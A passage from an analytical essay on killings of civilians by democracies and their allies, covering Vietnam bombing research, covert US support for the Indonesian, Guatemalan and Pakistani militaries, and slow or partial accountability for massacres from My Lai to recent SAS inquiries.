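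The division's defenders said that many guerrillas carried no weapon and that others lost theirs in the canals and rice fields when helicopters attacked them at night. This could explain part of the gap, but the army's own investigators did not think it explained most of it. Ewell did not regret the approach. In a 1974 official army publication, he and a co-author wrote that the only way to overcome Viet Cong control was "by brute force".

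The Vietnamese government estimates that more than 3 million people died in the whole conflict from 1954 to 1975, including over 2 million civilians. A study in the *British Medical Journal* in 2008 put the total at 3.8 million. All sides killed civilians, and estimates of how many each side killed vary widely.

### Whether the bombing worked

There are good reasons to expect indiscriminate violence to fail. If an army kills only people who help the guerrillas, villagers can stay safe by not helping. If it bombs whole villages, refusing to help offers no protection, and joining the guerrillas may be safer because guerrillas know how to hide. But bombing might also persuade a whole village that the guerrillas cannot protect it, and the villagers might then force them out.

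Kocher and colleagues studied more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam, using records of almost every bomb load dropped there. They found that heavier bombing led to more Viet Cong control over the following months. But American planes bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong or gaining strength. Kocher and colleagues tried to correct for this by using Viet Cong activity in July and August 1969 to predict the bombing in September. Dell and Querubin object that guerrilla activity in the summer could affect activity in the autumn even without any bombing.

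Their own method relies on the way a computer rounded hamlets' security scores. From about mid-1969, the computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score between 1 and 5, with low scores meaning insecure, and rounded it to a whole number before printing it. A hamlet at 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one at 2.51 as a 3, although they were practically identical. Planners used the printed numbers as one factor in choosing targets, so hamlets just below a rounding threshold received more bombs than those just above.

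The two groups of hamlets were similar before the computer scored them, and Dell and Querubin found no sign that commanders used the scores to allocate ground troops. Later differences between the groups are therefore probably due to the bombing. They also checked a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to the planners, and found that falling below a threshold then made no difference.

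The table gives their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a squad of local guerrillas | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | -25 |
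| Residents have access to a primary school | -16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist organisations | -13 |

The first change is very large, since only 38 per cent of the sample had a guerrilla squad. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them, but few people left.

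Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on firepower and large raids on one side, while the Marines on the other stationed small units in villages and paid for development projects. The Viet Cong attacked less often on the Marines' side, and people there had a better opinion of the United States. Other differences between the Army and the Marines may have contributed to this.

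This is strong evidence that bombing populated areas backfired in Vietnam, but bombing may not have the same effect everywhere. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya, much of it fired almost at random by drunken soldiers, reduced rebel attacks from the villages it hit. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the Chechen rebels were local groups whom villagers could influence, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support. They also point out that attacks can fall because rebels fully control a village and no longer need to fight there.

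In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes used Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa to study when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. Downes's conditions, as Plakoudas summarises them, are that the population and the area must be small, the guerrillas must have no help from abroad, and the local people must be firmly committed to them. Vietnam did not meet the first three conditions. Because indiscriminate violence sometimes works, and commanders can always believe that it will work in their war, it is unsafe to assume that democracies will learn that killing guerrillas' supporters is futile and stop doing it.

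### Do democracies lose because voters reject brutality?

The political scientist Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that voters eventually stop the killing. In his view, a powerful democracy could defeat most guerrillas if it were brutal enough, but its educated citizens will tolerate neither the brutality nor heavy losses among their own soldiers. Governments respond with secrecy and deception, and opposition grows when people find out. His main cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

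All three are democracies that failed. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that such studies cannot show that democracy caused the failures, because they do not measure how often dictatorships fail. Democracies also tend to fight guerrillas as foreign occupiers, in wars they can leave, whereas most dictatorships fight rebels at home and cannot withdraw. If occupiers usually lose, democracies will have a bad record even if their voters have no influence.

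Lyall therefore assembled data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and used matching, which compares wars fought by democracies with wars fought by autocracies in similar circumstances. He found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war. A conference paper by the political scientist Shale Horowitz, however, finds that highly authoritarian regimes have shorter civil wars and democracies longer ones. It also finds that low tolerance for the costs of war is the weakest explanation for the difference, which counts against Merom's theory too, since in that theory voters make a war too costly to continue.

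Neither test measured how many civilians each side killed. Voters who dislike brutality might get their army to kill fewer civilians without changing who wins. Lyall's result does show that, on average, such voters do not make democracies lose more often than similar autocracies, so we need other evidence to expect public opinion to end a brutal campaign.

The history of these wars only partly supports the idea that voters at home force a change of course. French voters approved self-determination for Algeria by a large majority in January 1961, after the army had broken up most of the FLN's large units inside the country. That fits Merom's account, though the war had lasted six years and voters were also tired of its cost and of sending conscripts. The Dutch gave up Indonesia in 1949 largely because the United States threatened to withhold aid, which fits Appel and Prorok's work on pressure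 from allies and trading partners. In the Philippines and Kenya, the guerrillas were defeated before voters at home forced any change. The rebels in Kenya inflicted only about 200 casualties on the army and police, so few British families had a personal reason to object to the war.

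## Covert action and support for killing by allied governments

When an allied army does the killing, voters lose none of their own soldiers, and they may not know that their government is involved.

Some democracies have killed people abroad and hidden it. They have also given allied armies the names of people to kill, armed and trained those armies, and protected them from criticism. A government less directly involved in the killing is usually less to blame, but it may still have great influence, because an army that can find its own victims may need foreign aircraft and money. To judge that influence, it helps to ask what would probably have happened without the democracy's involvement.

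### The secret bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 President Nixon began secretly bombing Cambodia, a neutral country bordering South Vietnam, to destroy North Vietnamese bases there. The bombers took off with targets in South Vietnam, and radar operators on the ground then redirected them across the border. Hal Knight, an air force major who supervised radar crews, burned the real coordinates and reported that the bombs had fallen in South Vietnam. In fourteen months the bombers flew more than 3,800 sorties and dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs.

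The military chiefs in Washington knew that peasants lived near the bases and expected the raids to kill some of them. No other country would have carried out these raids, so the United States bears full responsibility for the deaths.

Nobody has a reliable count of deaths in the secret phase. The usual estimate, 50,000 to 150,000 civilian deaths, covers all the American bombing of Cambodia up to August 1973. In 2006 the historians Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan argued that the toll was higher, because an air force database appeared to show 2.7 million tons of bombs, about five times the earlier figure. They later accepted a total of about 500,000 tons, which removes their reason for raising the toll. The demographer Marek Sliwinski estimated about 40,000 deaths.

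About half the bombs fell in the last six months, when the bombing was public. Secrecy had helped Nixon start bombing a neutral country, but he did not need secrecy to keep bombing it.

### Names for the Indonesian army

On 1 October 1965 a group of Indonesian officers, working with a few leaders of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI), killed six generals. General Suharto crushed the plot, and the army blamed the whole party, which was legal and had about three million members. Soldiers and civilian militias then killed alleged communists across the country. *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the death toll at up to 500,000 by March 1966.

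According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American diplomats told Washington in April 1966 that they did not know whether the death toll in Indonesia was closer to 100,000 or 1,000,000, and that they preferred to give the press lower estimates. One of them, Richard Howland, later estimated 105,000 deaths, partly because he accepted an Indonesian officer's figure of 6,000 for Bali. The embassy had reported estimates of 80,000 for Bali.

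*Ex-agents say CIA compiled death lists for Indonesians* (Kadane, 1990) draws on interviews with the Americans involved. Robert Martens, a diplomat, led a group of embassy and CIA officers who spent two years listing communists. He gave as many as 5,000 names to an Indonesian minister's aide, and the minister passed them to Suharto's headquarters. American officials then ticked off the names of people the army had killed or captured. Martens said he probably had "a lot of blood on my hands, but that's not all bad". The ambassador, Marshall Green, acknowledged approving the release of the names. The CIA denied any involvement, though its former deputy station chief in Jakarta said its agents had helped to draw up the lists.

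Even if the army had killed everyone Martens named, they would make up only 1 per cent of the deaths if 500,000 people died, or 5 per cent if 105,000 did. Edward Masters, his superior at the embassy, believed that the army had its own, less complete lists. According to *CIA Stalling State Department Histories* (Blanton 2001), Green reported in August 1966 that Indonesian security officials seemed to lack "even the simplest overt information on PKI leadership". So without the American names, some local organisers would probably have survived. Most of the victims were ordinary villagers, whom the soldiers and militias could find without the embassy's help.

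The evidence about radios is mixed. On 14 October, Green (1965) said in *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State* that an American officer would covertly hand over three portable radios for the generals' guards. On 10 November an Indonesian general, Sukendro, asked for about a dozen more for senior commanders and for a voice network linking Jakarta to the regional commands. The network would back up the army's existing telegraph and telephone links, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand to the Department of State*. Washington had agreed to send $100,000 of medical supplies and was considering $50,000 of communications equipment.

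In a 1997 letter, Kadane gave a more serious account, based on interviews with former officials. She wrote that the US Air Force secretly flew in powerful radios while Suharto was deciding whether to attack, and that American intelligence then listened to orders to kill particular people. The telegrams suggest that most of the equipment came later, though they may not record every shipment. A missionary reported 3,500 killings around Kediri, in East Java, between 4 and 9 November, before Sukendro made his request, so the army evidently did not need a new radio network to start killing.

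The United States probably affected the killing more through its earlier training of Indonesian forces and its encouragement. Garlie (2026) describes how successive American governments, from 1949, built up the army and a police brigade that later carried out the killings. The historian Geoffrey Robinson blames the Indonesian army above all, but says that American and British support made the violence possible. In a talk reported by McInerny (2018), he said that this support increased even as it became clear that many thousands of civilians were dying. The army therefore had little reason to fear that the United States would withdraw its help over a massacre.

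CIA officials knew they might be arming people who were not yet a legal government. They wrote in the *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1965) that they could not say whether arms were vital to the army's success. They still thought refusing was riskier, because the army might lose its political advantage and the United States might lose a rare opportunity. On 2 December Green endorsed a payment of 50 million rupiahs to a civilian group that was carrying out much of the repression. The Los Angeles Times (2001) puts the planned aid at tens of thousands of dollars.

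Martens, in *The Indonesian Turning Point*, defends American policy by arguing that Indonesia was about to become a communist state. He thinks President Sukarno was behind the attack on the generals and wanted to clear the way for communism. If Martens was right, the United States had good reason to support the army against Sukarno. But that would not justify killing unarmed party members, and the embassy had evidence that many of them knew nothing of the plot. In November 1965 the embassy reported an Australian journalist's finding that communists in Central Java were confused and had received no warning.

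### Training and arms in Guatemala

In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. From 1960 to 1996, military-dominated governments fought a civil war against left-wing guerrillas. A truth commission that the United Nations helped to set up estimated in 1999 that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared. The commission registered 42,275 victims and attributed 93 per cent of the violations it documented to the state and allied paramilitaries. It concluded that the state had committed acts of genocide against Maya communities between 1981 and 1983.

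The commission found that American training in counterinsurgency and support for Guatemala's intelligence services had a significant bearing on these violations. It also found that the CIA and other American agencies had supported some illegal state operations.

The worst killing in Guatemala came after the United States had largely stopped its open military aid. Guatemala rejected the aid in 1977 because President Jimmy Carter's government had criticised its human rights record, and it bought weapons from other suppliers, including Israel. By then, American training had already helped to create the army's officers and intelligence system. Ending the aid so late did not undo these effects, and it may have reduced American influence.

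Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, wanted to restore the relationship. In December 1982 he met Guatemala's military ruler, Efraín Ríos Montt, and said that critics were giving him "a bum rap". The CIA had already reported that the army was destroying villages. Within days of the meeting, soldiers killed more than 200 people at Dos Erres. Reagan's support showed the army that Washington would overlook what it was doing, but did not cause that massacre.

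### Protecting Pakistan in 1971

In December 1970 the Awami League, a party based in East Pakistan, won a majority in Pakistan's first free national election. Yahya Khan, the country's military ruler, postponed the new assembly. On 25 March 1971 his army, drawn mainly from West Pakistan, attacked the party's supporters, students and Hindus. The independence leader Mujibur Rahman put the total death toll at three million, while a Pakistani inquiry put it at 26,000. Many historians think several hundred thousand people died. Ten million refugees had reached India by the end of the year, according to the historian Volker Prott.

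American diplomats reported the killing almost at once. On 31 March Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 people had died there in less than a week. Twenty officials then protested against their government's silence in the *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*, writing that the "overworked term genocide is applicable". Blood endorsed the protest without signing it, and nine specialists in Washington supported it. The State Department replied that reports of atrocities conflicted. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, soon removed Blood from his post.

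Documents published in *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002) show why Nixon protected Yahya. Yahya was carrying messages between Washington and China, whose government the United States did not recognise, and Nixon also liked him personally. On a policy paper in April, Nixon wrote, "Don't squeeze Yahya at this time". In a handwritten letter in August, he thanked Yahya for helping to arrange the contact with China.

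The United States formally cut off military aid, but Nixon and Kissinger discussed sending Pakistan fighter planes through other countries. Kissinger told Nixon that Jordan had sent 17, according to The Daily Star's *It's Pak carnage with US supply*. An embassy cable suggests that Iran also passed on American F-5 fighters. These planes were sent for Pakistan's war with India, which began in December, so they contributed little to the earlier massacres. The American weapons that Pakistan already had contributed more. Kenneth Keating, the American ambassador to India, complained in March that the army was using them in the repression.

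Nixon could not have stopped the attack of 25 March, because Yahya did not need his permission. But the killing lasted almost nine months, and Pakistan needed foreign loans. The historian Gary Bass argues in *The Blood Telegram* (2013) that Nixon and Kissinger could have pressured Yahya and chose not to. They replied to such criticism that quiet diplomacy would achieve more and that the opening to China made the world safer. The China argument is strongest for the spring, when the United States and China needed Yahya to carry messages between them. After Kissinger reached Beijing in July, they had a direct channel through Paris, but Nixon still protected Yahya.

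### What secrecy does to accountability

Very few people decided to help the Indonesian army. The 303 Committee, a small group of senior officials who approved covert operations, cleared the medical aid by telephone, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Thailand*. Kadane writes that the embassy meanwhile told reporters it had no information about the army's campaign.

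The table compares when four secret policies were in effect with when substantial evidence about them became public.

| What officials hid | Period | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Cambodia | 1969–70 | 1973 |
| Names given to the Indonesian army | 1965–66 | 1990 |
| Transfers of planes to Pakistan | 1971 | partly in 1972, in detail by 2002 |
| CIA payments to the Guatemalan military | into the 1990s | 1995 |

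Nixon told only a handful of sympathetic legislators about the raids on Cambodia. The *New York Times* reported them in May 1969, but the story caused little protest, and the administration tapped the telephones of officials and journalists to find the source. Knight's later letter to a senator led to public hearings in July 1973. Congress had already voted to end all bombing of Cambodia by mid-August, so it acted against the public campaign before it had established the facts about the secret one. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment against Nixon but rejected, by 26 votes to 12, a fourth about concealing the bombing.

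In Pakistan's case, exposure came quickly but had little effect. The columnist Jack Anderson published leaked documents in December 1971 and January 1972, according to *Superpower Relations*, and won a Pulitzer Prize for the reporting. By then the war was over and Bangladesh was independent. Nixon won re-election by a landslide in November 1972.

Abuses in Guatemala received more attention in Washington when the victims were Americans or their relatives. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel whom investigators linked to the murder of an American innkeeper and the disappearance of a guerrilla married to an American lawyer. The CIA had also continued to fund the Guatemalan military after the United States cut off open aid in 1990. Its director dismissed two senior officers and introduced rules on recruiting informants with records of abuse.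 There had been no such dismissals in the 1980s over the killing of tens of thousands of Maya. In 1999 President Bill Clinton admitted that it had been wrong to support Guatemalan forces engaged in widespread repression.

Government historians also struggled to publish the record on Indonesia. In 1990 the CIA removed its own role in the 1953 Iranian coup from an official volume on Iran. The chair of the State Department's historical advisory committee resigned, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring the official series to cover covert operations. The CIA still held up the Indonesia volume. Blanton reports that the National Security Archive got a copy in 2001 because the government printers had sent some to bookshops. The volume omitted the entire text of a CIA memorandum written the day after Green endorsed the payment of 50 million rupiahs.

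The CIA's action in Guatemala was one of many such operations. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, compared with six open ones. About four in ten covert attempts succeeded, and in most of the 64 the United States supported authoritarian forces. O'Rourke also found that countries whose governments the United States toppled were later more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing. This does not prove that the operations caused the violence, because the United States often intervened in countries that were already unstable.

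### Handing violence to militias

Governments also hide killing by leaving it to militias. *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell 2015) found more than 200 informal relationships between states and militias around the world. Weak democracies and governments that received aid from democracies were especially likely to have them. A government that fears losing votes or aid has a reason to use militias, so scrutiny by democracies may shift killing to them without preventing it.

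Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, reports a concern that the recent fall in recorded killing by governments partly reflects such outsourcing. But the political scientist Jessica Stanton found in 2015 that militias usually attacked civilians where the government's own troops did, and often held back where the troops did not. This suggests many governments use militias for cheap manpower and local knowledge, rather than to hide attacks on civilians that their regular forces avoid.

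In Indonesia the army used militias on a large scale, and its own soldiers also killed. The use of militias later helped the army present the massacres as spontaneous popular anger. Robinson rejects that account because the army recruited the militias and the methods of killing were very similar across the country.

### Drone strikes and disputed counts

The CIA began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004, and for years officials would neither confirm nor deny them, although newspapers reported them regularly. The scholars Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich call this implausible deniability. The practice fools few people, but it makes questioning officials harder for courts and legislators. In 2013 an American appeals court ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had any interest in drones, because the president and other officials had already discussed them in public.

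In 2016 President Barack Obama's government said that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit organisation, estimated 380 to 801 for the same period. The Bureau relied heavily on press reports from places where journalists could not always tell fighters from civilians. The government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, but it had a reason to report low numbers and published little that would let anyone check them.

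Congress's intelligence committees reviewed the strikes. In 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's committee, said that civilian deaths each year were typically "in the single digits". Her figures came from the executive branch. Secret briefings are a weak check if the agency that carries out the killing also counts the dead. Obama ordered annual public reports on civilian deaths, but in 2019 Donald Trump ended the requirement for strikes outside war zones.

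Defenders of the strikes point out that the strikes killed al-Qaeda leaders who were planning attacks, and that a Pakistani ground offensive might have killed or displaced many more people. This is plausible for some strikes, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of civilians killed.

### Strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the Trump administration called drug smugglers. Two of them survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them as they clung to the wreckage. By the end of 2025 the administration had announced about 35 such strikes, which killed at least 115 people, and the strikes continued in 2026.

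The administration posted videos of the attacks, so they were not covert. But it kept its main legal opinion secret and rarely named the dead or published evidence against them. It told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and could therefore kill their members as enemy fighters. Many legal scholars reply that smuggling is a crime rather than an armed attack, and that the coast guard can stop boats and arrest their crews. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called the strikes extrajudicial killings.

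If the critics are right, the deaths are democide, because the government killed unarmed suspects without trial. It is also hard to know whether the targets were smugglers. After a strike in October 2025, the United States sent one survivor home to Ecuador, where prosecutors released him for lack of evidence. The administration argued that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but most of those deaths involve fentanyl, which traffickers mainly bring in overland from Mexico.

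In 2025 both the Senate and the House of Representatives voted down resolutions to stop the strikes. In January 2026 relatives of two men from Trinidad sued the American government over the men's deaths. As with drones, legislators had the power to act, but publicity alone did not persuade enough of them to do so.

### Arms for Yemen and Gaza

The best defence of arming a violent ally is that the supplier can restrain it. In August 1982 Reagan telephoned Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to demand that he stop bombing Beirut, and Begin ordered a halt within about half an hour. In December 1983 Vice-President George H. W. Bush warned El Salvador's officers that they would lose American support if death squads continued to murder civilians, and the number of murders fell. These cases show that a supplier can have real influence, which makes it harder to excuse one that has it and does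 not use it.

Arms can also increase the killing. Chae found that in civil conflicts between 1990 and 2011, militarily stronger autocracies were more likely to attack civilians and stronger democracies less likely. Military strength was also associated with more attacks on ethnic groups that had no share of political power, whatever the type of government. The study shows a correlation and covers only internal conflicts, but it gives arms suppliers reason to ask who can hold the recipient to account.

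Saudi Arabia's bombing of Yemen depended on American and British aircraft, bombs and maintenance, so withholding them would probably have reduced it. In August 2018 an American-made bomb hit a bus and killed 40 boys on a school trip. The United States stopped refuelling Saudi-led aircraft that November. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the war, but Trump vetoed the resolution, so the president could overrule voters' representatives even when they knew what was happening and objected.

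Israel produces many of its own weapons but relies on the United States for combat aircraft and most of its heavy bombs. Without American supplies it could still have fought in Gaza, but it would have had to ration its bombing. In May 2024 Joe Biden held back one shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because he feared their use in the crowded city of Rafah. Donald Trump released it in January 2025. Supporters of the supplies argue that Israel needed them to defend itself against Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran, and that cutting them off would have encouraged its enemies.

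The Leahy law already bars American assistance to any foreign military unit when there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights. In 2024 the State Department concluded that five Israeli units had committed such violations before the Gaza war. It kept all five eligible, saying Israel had dealt with the cases. Charles Blaha, who once ran the office that vets foreign units, said the department treated Israel more leniently than other countries. The law is also hard to apply when the United States supplies weapons in bulk and does not track which unit receives them.

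Courts have mostly let governments decide what support to give allies. In January 2024 the American judge Jeffrey White found it plausible that Israel's conduct amounted to genocide, but dismissed a case against Biden because he thought the constitution left foreign policy to the elected branches. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reconsider the export licence.

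Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, but exempted F-35 parts that reach Israel through a shared international supply. The Palestinian organisation Al-Haq challenged the exemption and lost in the High Court in June 2025. The judges said the question was for ministers, who answer to Parliament and ultimately to the electorate, but people in Gaza have no vote in British elections.

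## How democracies uncover, punish and stop killing by their own forces

Democratic states have killed very large numbers of foreigners, but their defenders can still argue that these states correct themselves. Soldiers report what their comrades did, newspapers print it, courts punish some of the killers, and governments change the rules. Democracies also rarely treat their own voters as they treated villagers abroad. Much of the evidence of these killings supports this view, because it comes from the democracies' own institutions. The US Army's Inspector General estimated the civilian deaths in Operation Speedy Express, a British committee took General Dyer's testimony about Amritsar, and Dutch institutes overturned their government's account of the war in Indonesia.

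How reassuring this is depends on how long the exposure took, who paid for the crime, and whether the killing stopped.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 about a hundred American soldiers entered the South Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai expecting a battle. Nobody fired at them, and they spent the morning shooting villagers. The army later counted 347 dead. The Vietnamese memorial lists 504, including people another company killed nearby.

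Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his two crewmen to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and he had about ten people flown to safety. His report led a commander to halt the killing that day. But the brigade's own investigation concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident.

Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been at My Lai, heard about the massacre there from several men who had. In March 1969, after leaving the army, he wrote to about thirty officials and members of Congress. The army investigated and charged Lieutenant William Calley in September. The reporter Seymour Hersh published the story in November, twenty months after the massacre.

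The army charged about 25 men with the killings or the cover-up, but a court martial convicted only Calley, and sentenced him to life for murdering at least 22 people. President Nixon moved him to house arrest within days, the army shortened the sentence, and he was free after about three and a half years. In a Gallup poll, about four in five Americans disapproved of the verdict, many because they thought his superiors were equally guilty.

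In 1974 the Defense Department required the armed forces to train troops in the law of war and report suspected violations. The requirement came too late for the victims of Operation Speedy Express, which began nine months after the My Lai massacre, while the massacre was still secret.

### Hola and Rawagede

On 3 March 1959, guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death while following a prison official's plan to force detainees to work. The colonial government announced that the men had died after drinking from a water cart, but within about two months an inquest found that they had died of their injuries. The House of Commons debated the deaths in July, and Enoch Powell, a Conservative, attacked his own government for applying a lower standard in Africa than at home.

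The camp commandant had to retire, but nobody stood trial. The Conservatives won the next election, in October, with a larger majority. Still, the new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, ended the emergency in January 1960. He later said Hola had convinced him that Britain could not go on governing Africa as it had.

Kenya's police commissioner, Arthur Young, had resigned at the end of 1954 over unpunished abuses, years before the killings at Hola. Before independence in 1963, officials burned some of the files on the emergency and flew others to Britain, where the Foreign Office kept about 1,500 of them out of the public archives. In 2011 it admitted having them, after elderly Kenyans sued over their torture in the camps and historians helping them pressed for the missing papers. In 2013 the British government expressed regret and settled with 5,228 Kenyans for £19.9 million, or about £3,800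 each before legal costs. A judge later dismissed the claims of some 40,000 others, mainly because too much time had passed.

The Dutch case took even longer. On 9 December 1947 Dutch soldiers looking for a guerrilla commander surrounded the village of Rawagede, in West Java, separated the men and shot them. Dutch accounts give about 150 deaths, and Indonesian accounts 431. Within weeks, United Nations observers called the killing deliberate and ruthless, but the Dutch commander-in-chief and the colony's chief prosecutor agreed not to try the officer responsible. In 2011 a court in The Hague ruled that the state could not defeat claims by the victims' widows by arguing that they had sued too late. The government apologised, paid €20,000 to each successful claimant, and later offered the same to widows of men killed in other massacres.

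### Australia's special forces

In November 2020 Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, none of them in the heat of battle. He identified 25 soldiers as having taken part, some of them only once. He also found that in some cases patrol commanders had ordered new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill.

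The army itself had ordered the inquiry in 2016, after a sociologist it had hired heard soldiers talk about the killings. The public learned more in 2017, when the broadcaster ABC published files leaked by David McBride, a military lawyer. McBride mainly objected to how commanders treated their soldiers, but the files described the deaths of unarmed men and children. In 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison for the leak.

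Australian police have charged two former soldiers with murder. They charged Oliver Schulz in 2023, and helmet-camera footage shows him shooting a man lying in a field. In April 2026 they arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, the country's most decorated soldier, over the deaths of five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026). He denies murdering anyone. He had earlier sued the newspapers that accused him, and the judge found the allegations about four deaths substantially true on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. Roberts-Smith says the lawsuit cost his backer, the billionaire Kerry Stokes, more than $30 million, according to UA.News' *Roberts-Smith says lawsuit cost Stokes over $30m*. A smaller newspaper might not have been able to afford to defend the case.

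At a rally for Roberts-Smith, the politician Pauline Hanson asked why his superiors were not facing trial when he was only a corporal (HeadTopics, *Hanson Questions Superiors' Accountability in Roberts-Smith War Crimes Case at Brisbane Rally*). Her question is reasonable, though it is no defence to murder. Brereton found no evidence that senior officers knew of the killings, but he thought they bore moral responsibility. In 2024 the government took medals from a few of those officers.

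### Britain's special forces

British officers suspected the SAS, the army's main special forces regiment, of murder long before the public did. In February 2011 a senior special forces officer, known to a public inquiry as N1466, noticed that a night raid in Helmand had killed nine men but recovered only three weapons. He ordered a review of other raids and found the results "startlingly bad", according to the BBC's *SAS war crime evidence suppressed, inquiry hears*. He took the results to the director of special forces.

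British law required the director to tell the military police about possible serious crimes. N1466 says he instead ordered a review of tactics, for which an SAS officer spoke only to other members of the regiment. *War Crimes Allegations Against SAS Dismissed in a Day* (Norton-Taylor, 2026) reports that the head of the Special Boat Service, the SAS's naval counterpart, put another whistleblower's statement about murdered prisoners in a safe. The director who took over in 2012 denies N1466's allegations and says his commanders never raised any such concern with him.

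N1466 did not go to the police himself until January 2015, which he now regrets. He thinks some later deaths might not have happened if he had gone sooner, and mentions an August 2012 raid in which soldiers shot two young parents dead in bed and gravely wounded their infant sons.

The military police began Operation Northmoor in 2014. It covered 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. In 2016, during the murder investigation, a contractor permanently erased files from a special forces server, though the BBC reports that the public inquiry has since obtained backups. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable who reviewed Northmoor for the inquiry, called its closure "inappropriate and premature" because detectives were still interviewing Afghan witnesses. He had a higher opinion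 of a separate investigation into the shooting of four boys and young men aged 12 to 18, in which police referred one soldier to prosecutors on suspicion of murder. The prosecutors decided that there was too little evidence.

According to a later BBC report, defence officials privately told their minister in 2019 that allegations the BBC was about to broadcast were "broadly accurate", while the ministry's public response sought to deny them. In July 2022 the BBC programme *Panorama* reported 54 suspicious killings by one SAS unit in a six-month tour. The programme and two court cases about the failure to investigate led the government to set up a public inquiry in December 2022. The inquiry is examining allegations that soldiers murdered 80 or more people between 2010 and 2013.

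The newest evidence is a set of photographs, released by the UK inquiry on 10 November 2026, of Afghans whom the SAS killed in two raids in February 2011. Seventeen people died in the raids, the youngest of them aged 14 and 15. In the photographs, many appear to have head wounds, and some lie with their heads on pillows, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026). The SAS said at the time that Taliban fighters had fired first. Lieutenant Colonel John Harvey, who led the military police murder investigation, told the inquiry that his team thought the photographs could be vital evidence. His detectives repeatedly asked for further tests, but these never took place, according to Khaberni's Arabic report *أدلة جوهرية جديدة على جرائم حرب محتملة للقوات الخاصة البريطانية في أفغانستان*. Forensic specialists are now examining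 about 10,000 photographs from the raids.

The Afghanistan Inquiry is slow partly because the state is still its main source of information. The defence ministry unexpectedly disclosed another 97 million files, of which it thinks about 1,200 may be relevant, and lawyers now expect a report in 2028 (The Week, *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*). Most SAS personnel whom investigators approached refused to answer questions (Overton, 2026, *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*). The chair, Charles Haddon-Cave, said witnesses would continue to testify in private for reasons of national security (Afghanistan Inquiry, 2026, *Chair’s Opening Statement January 2026*).

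Former SAS members call the inquiry a witch hunt. Ed Butler, a former SAS brigadier, argues that investigators should judge soldiers by the law of armed conflict rather than human rights law. The choice could matter if the dead were Taliban fighters, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers shoot enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. But both kinds of law forbid killing prisoners and unarmed civilians.

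Some serving soldiers are now less willing to volunteer for missions on which they might have to shoot someone, according to anonymous interviews in the *Telegraph* relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s SAS Warns Troops Are Scared To Pull Trigger Over ‘Witch Hunts’* (2026). If this is true, the inquiry is affecting behaviour, as supporters of accountability want, but it may be deterring soldiers from lawful missions as well as from murder.

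### How long it took and who paid

The table counts the delay to the first substantial public evidence, which came well before any official account in most cases.

| Killing | Delay | Who exposed it | Punishment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawagede, 1947 | weeks | UN observers | none | apology and compensation from 2011 |
| Hola, 1959 | about 2 months | inquest, MPs | commandant retired | emergency ended in 1960 |
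| My Lai, 1968 | 20 months | Ridenhour, Hersh | one lieutenant, about 3½ years | training in the law of war |
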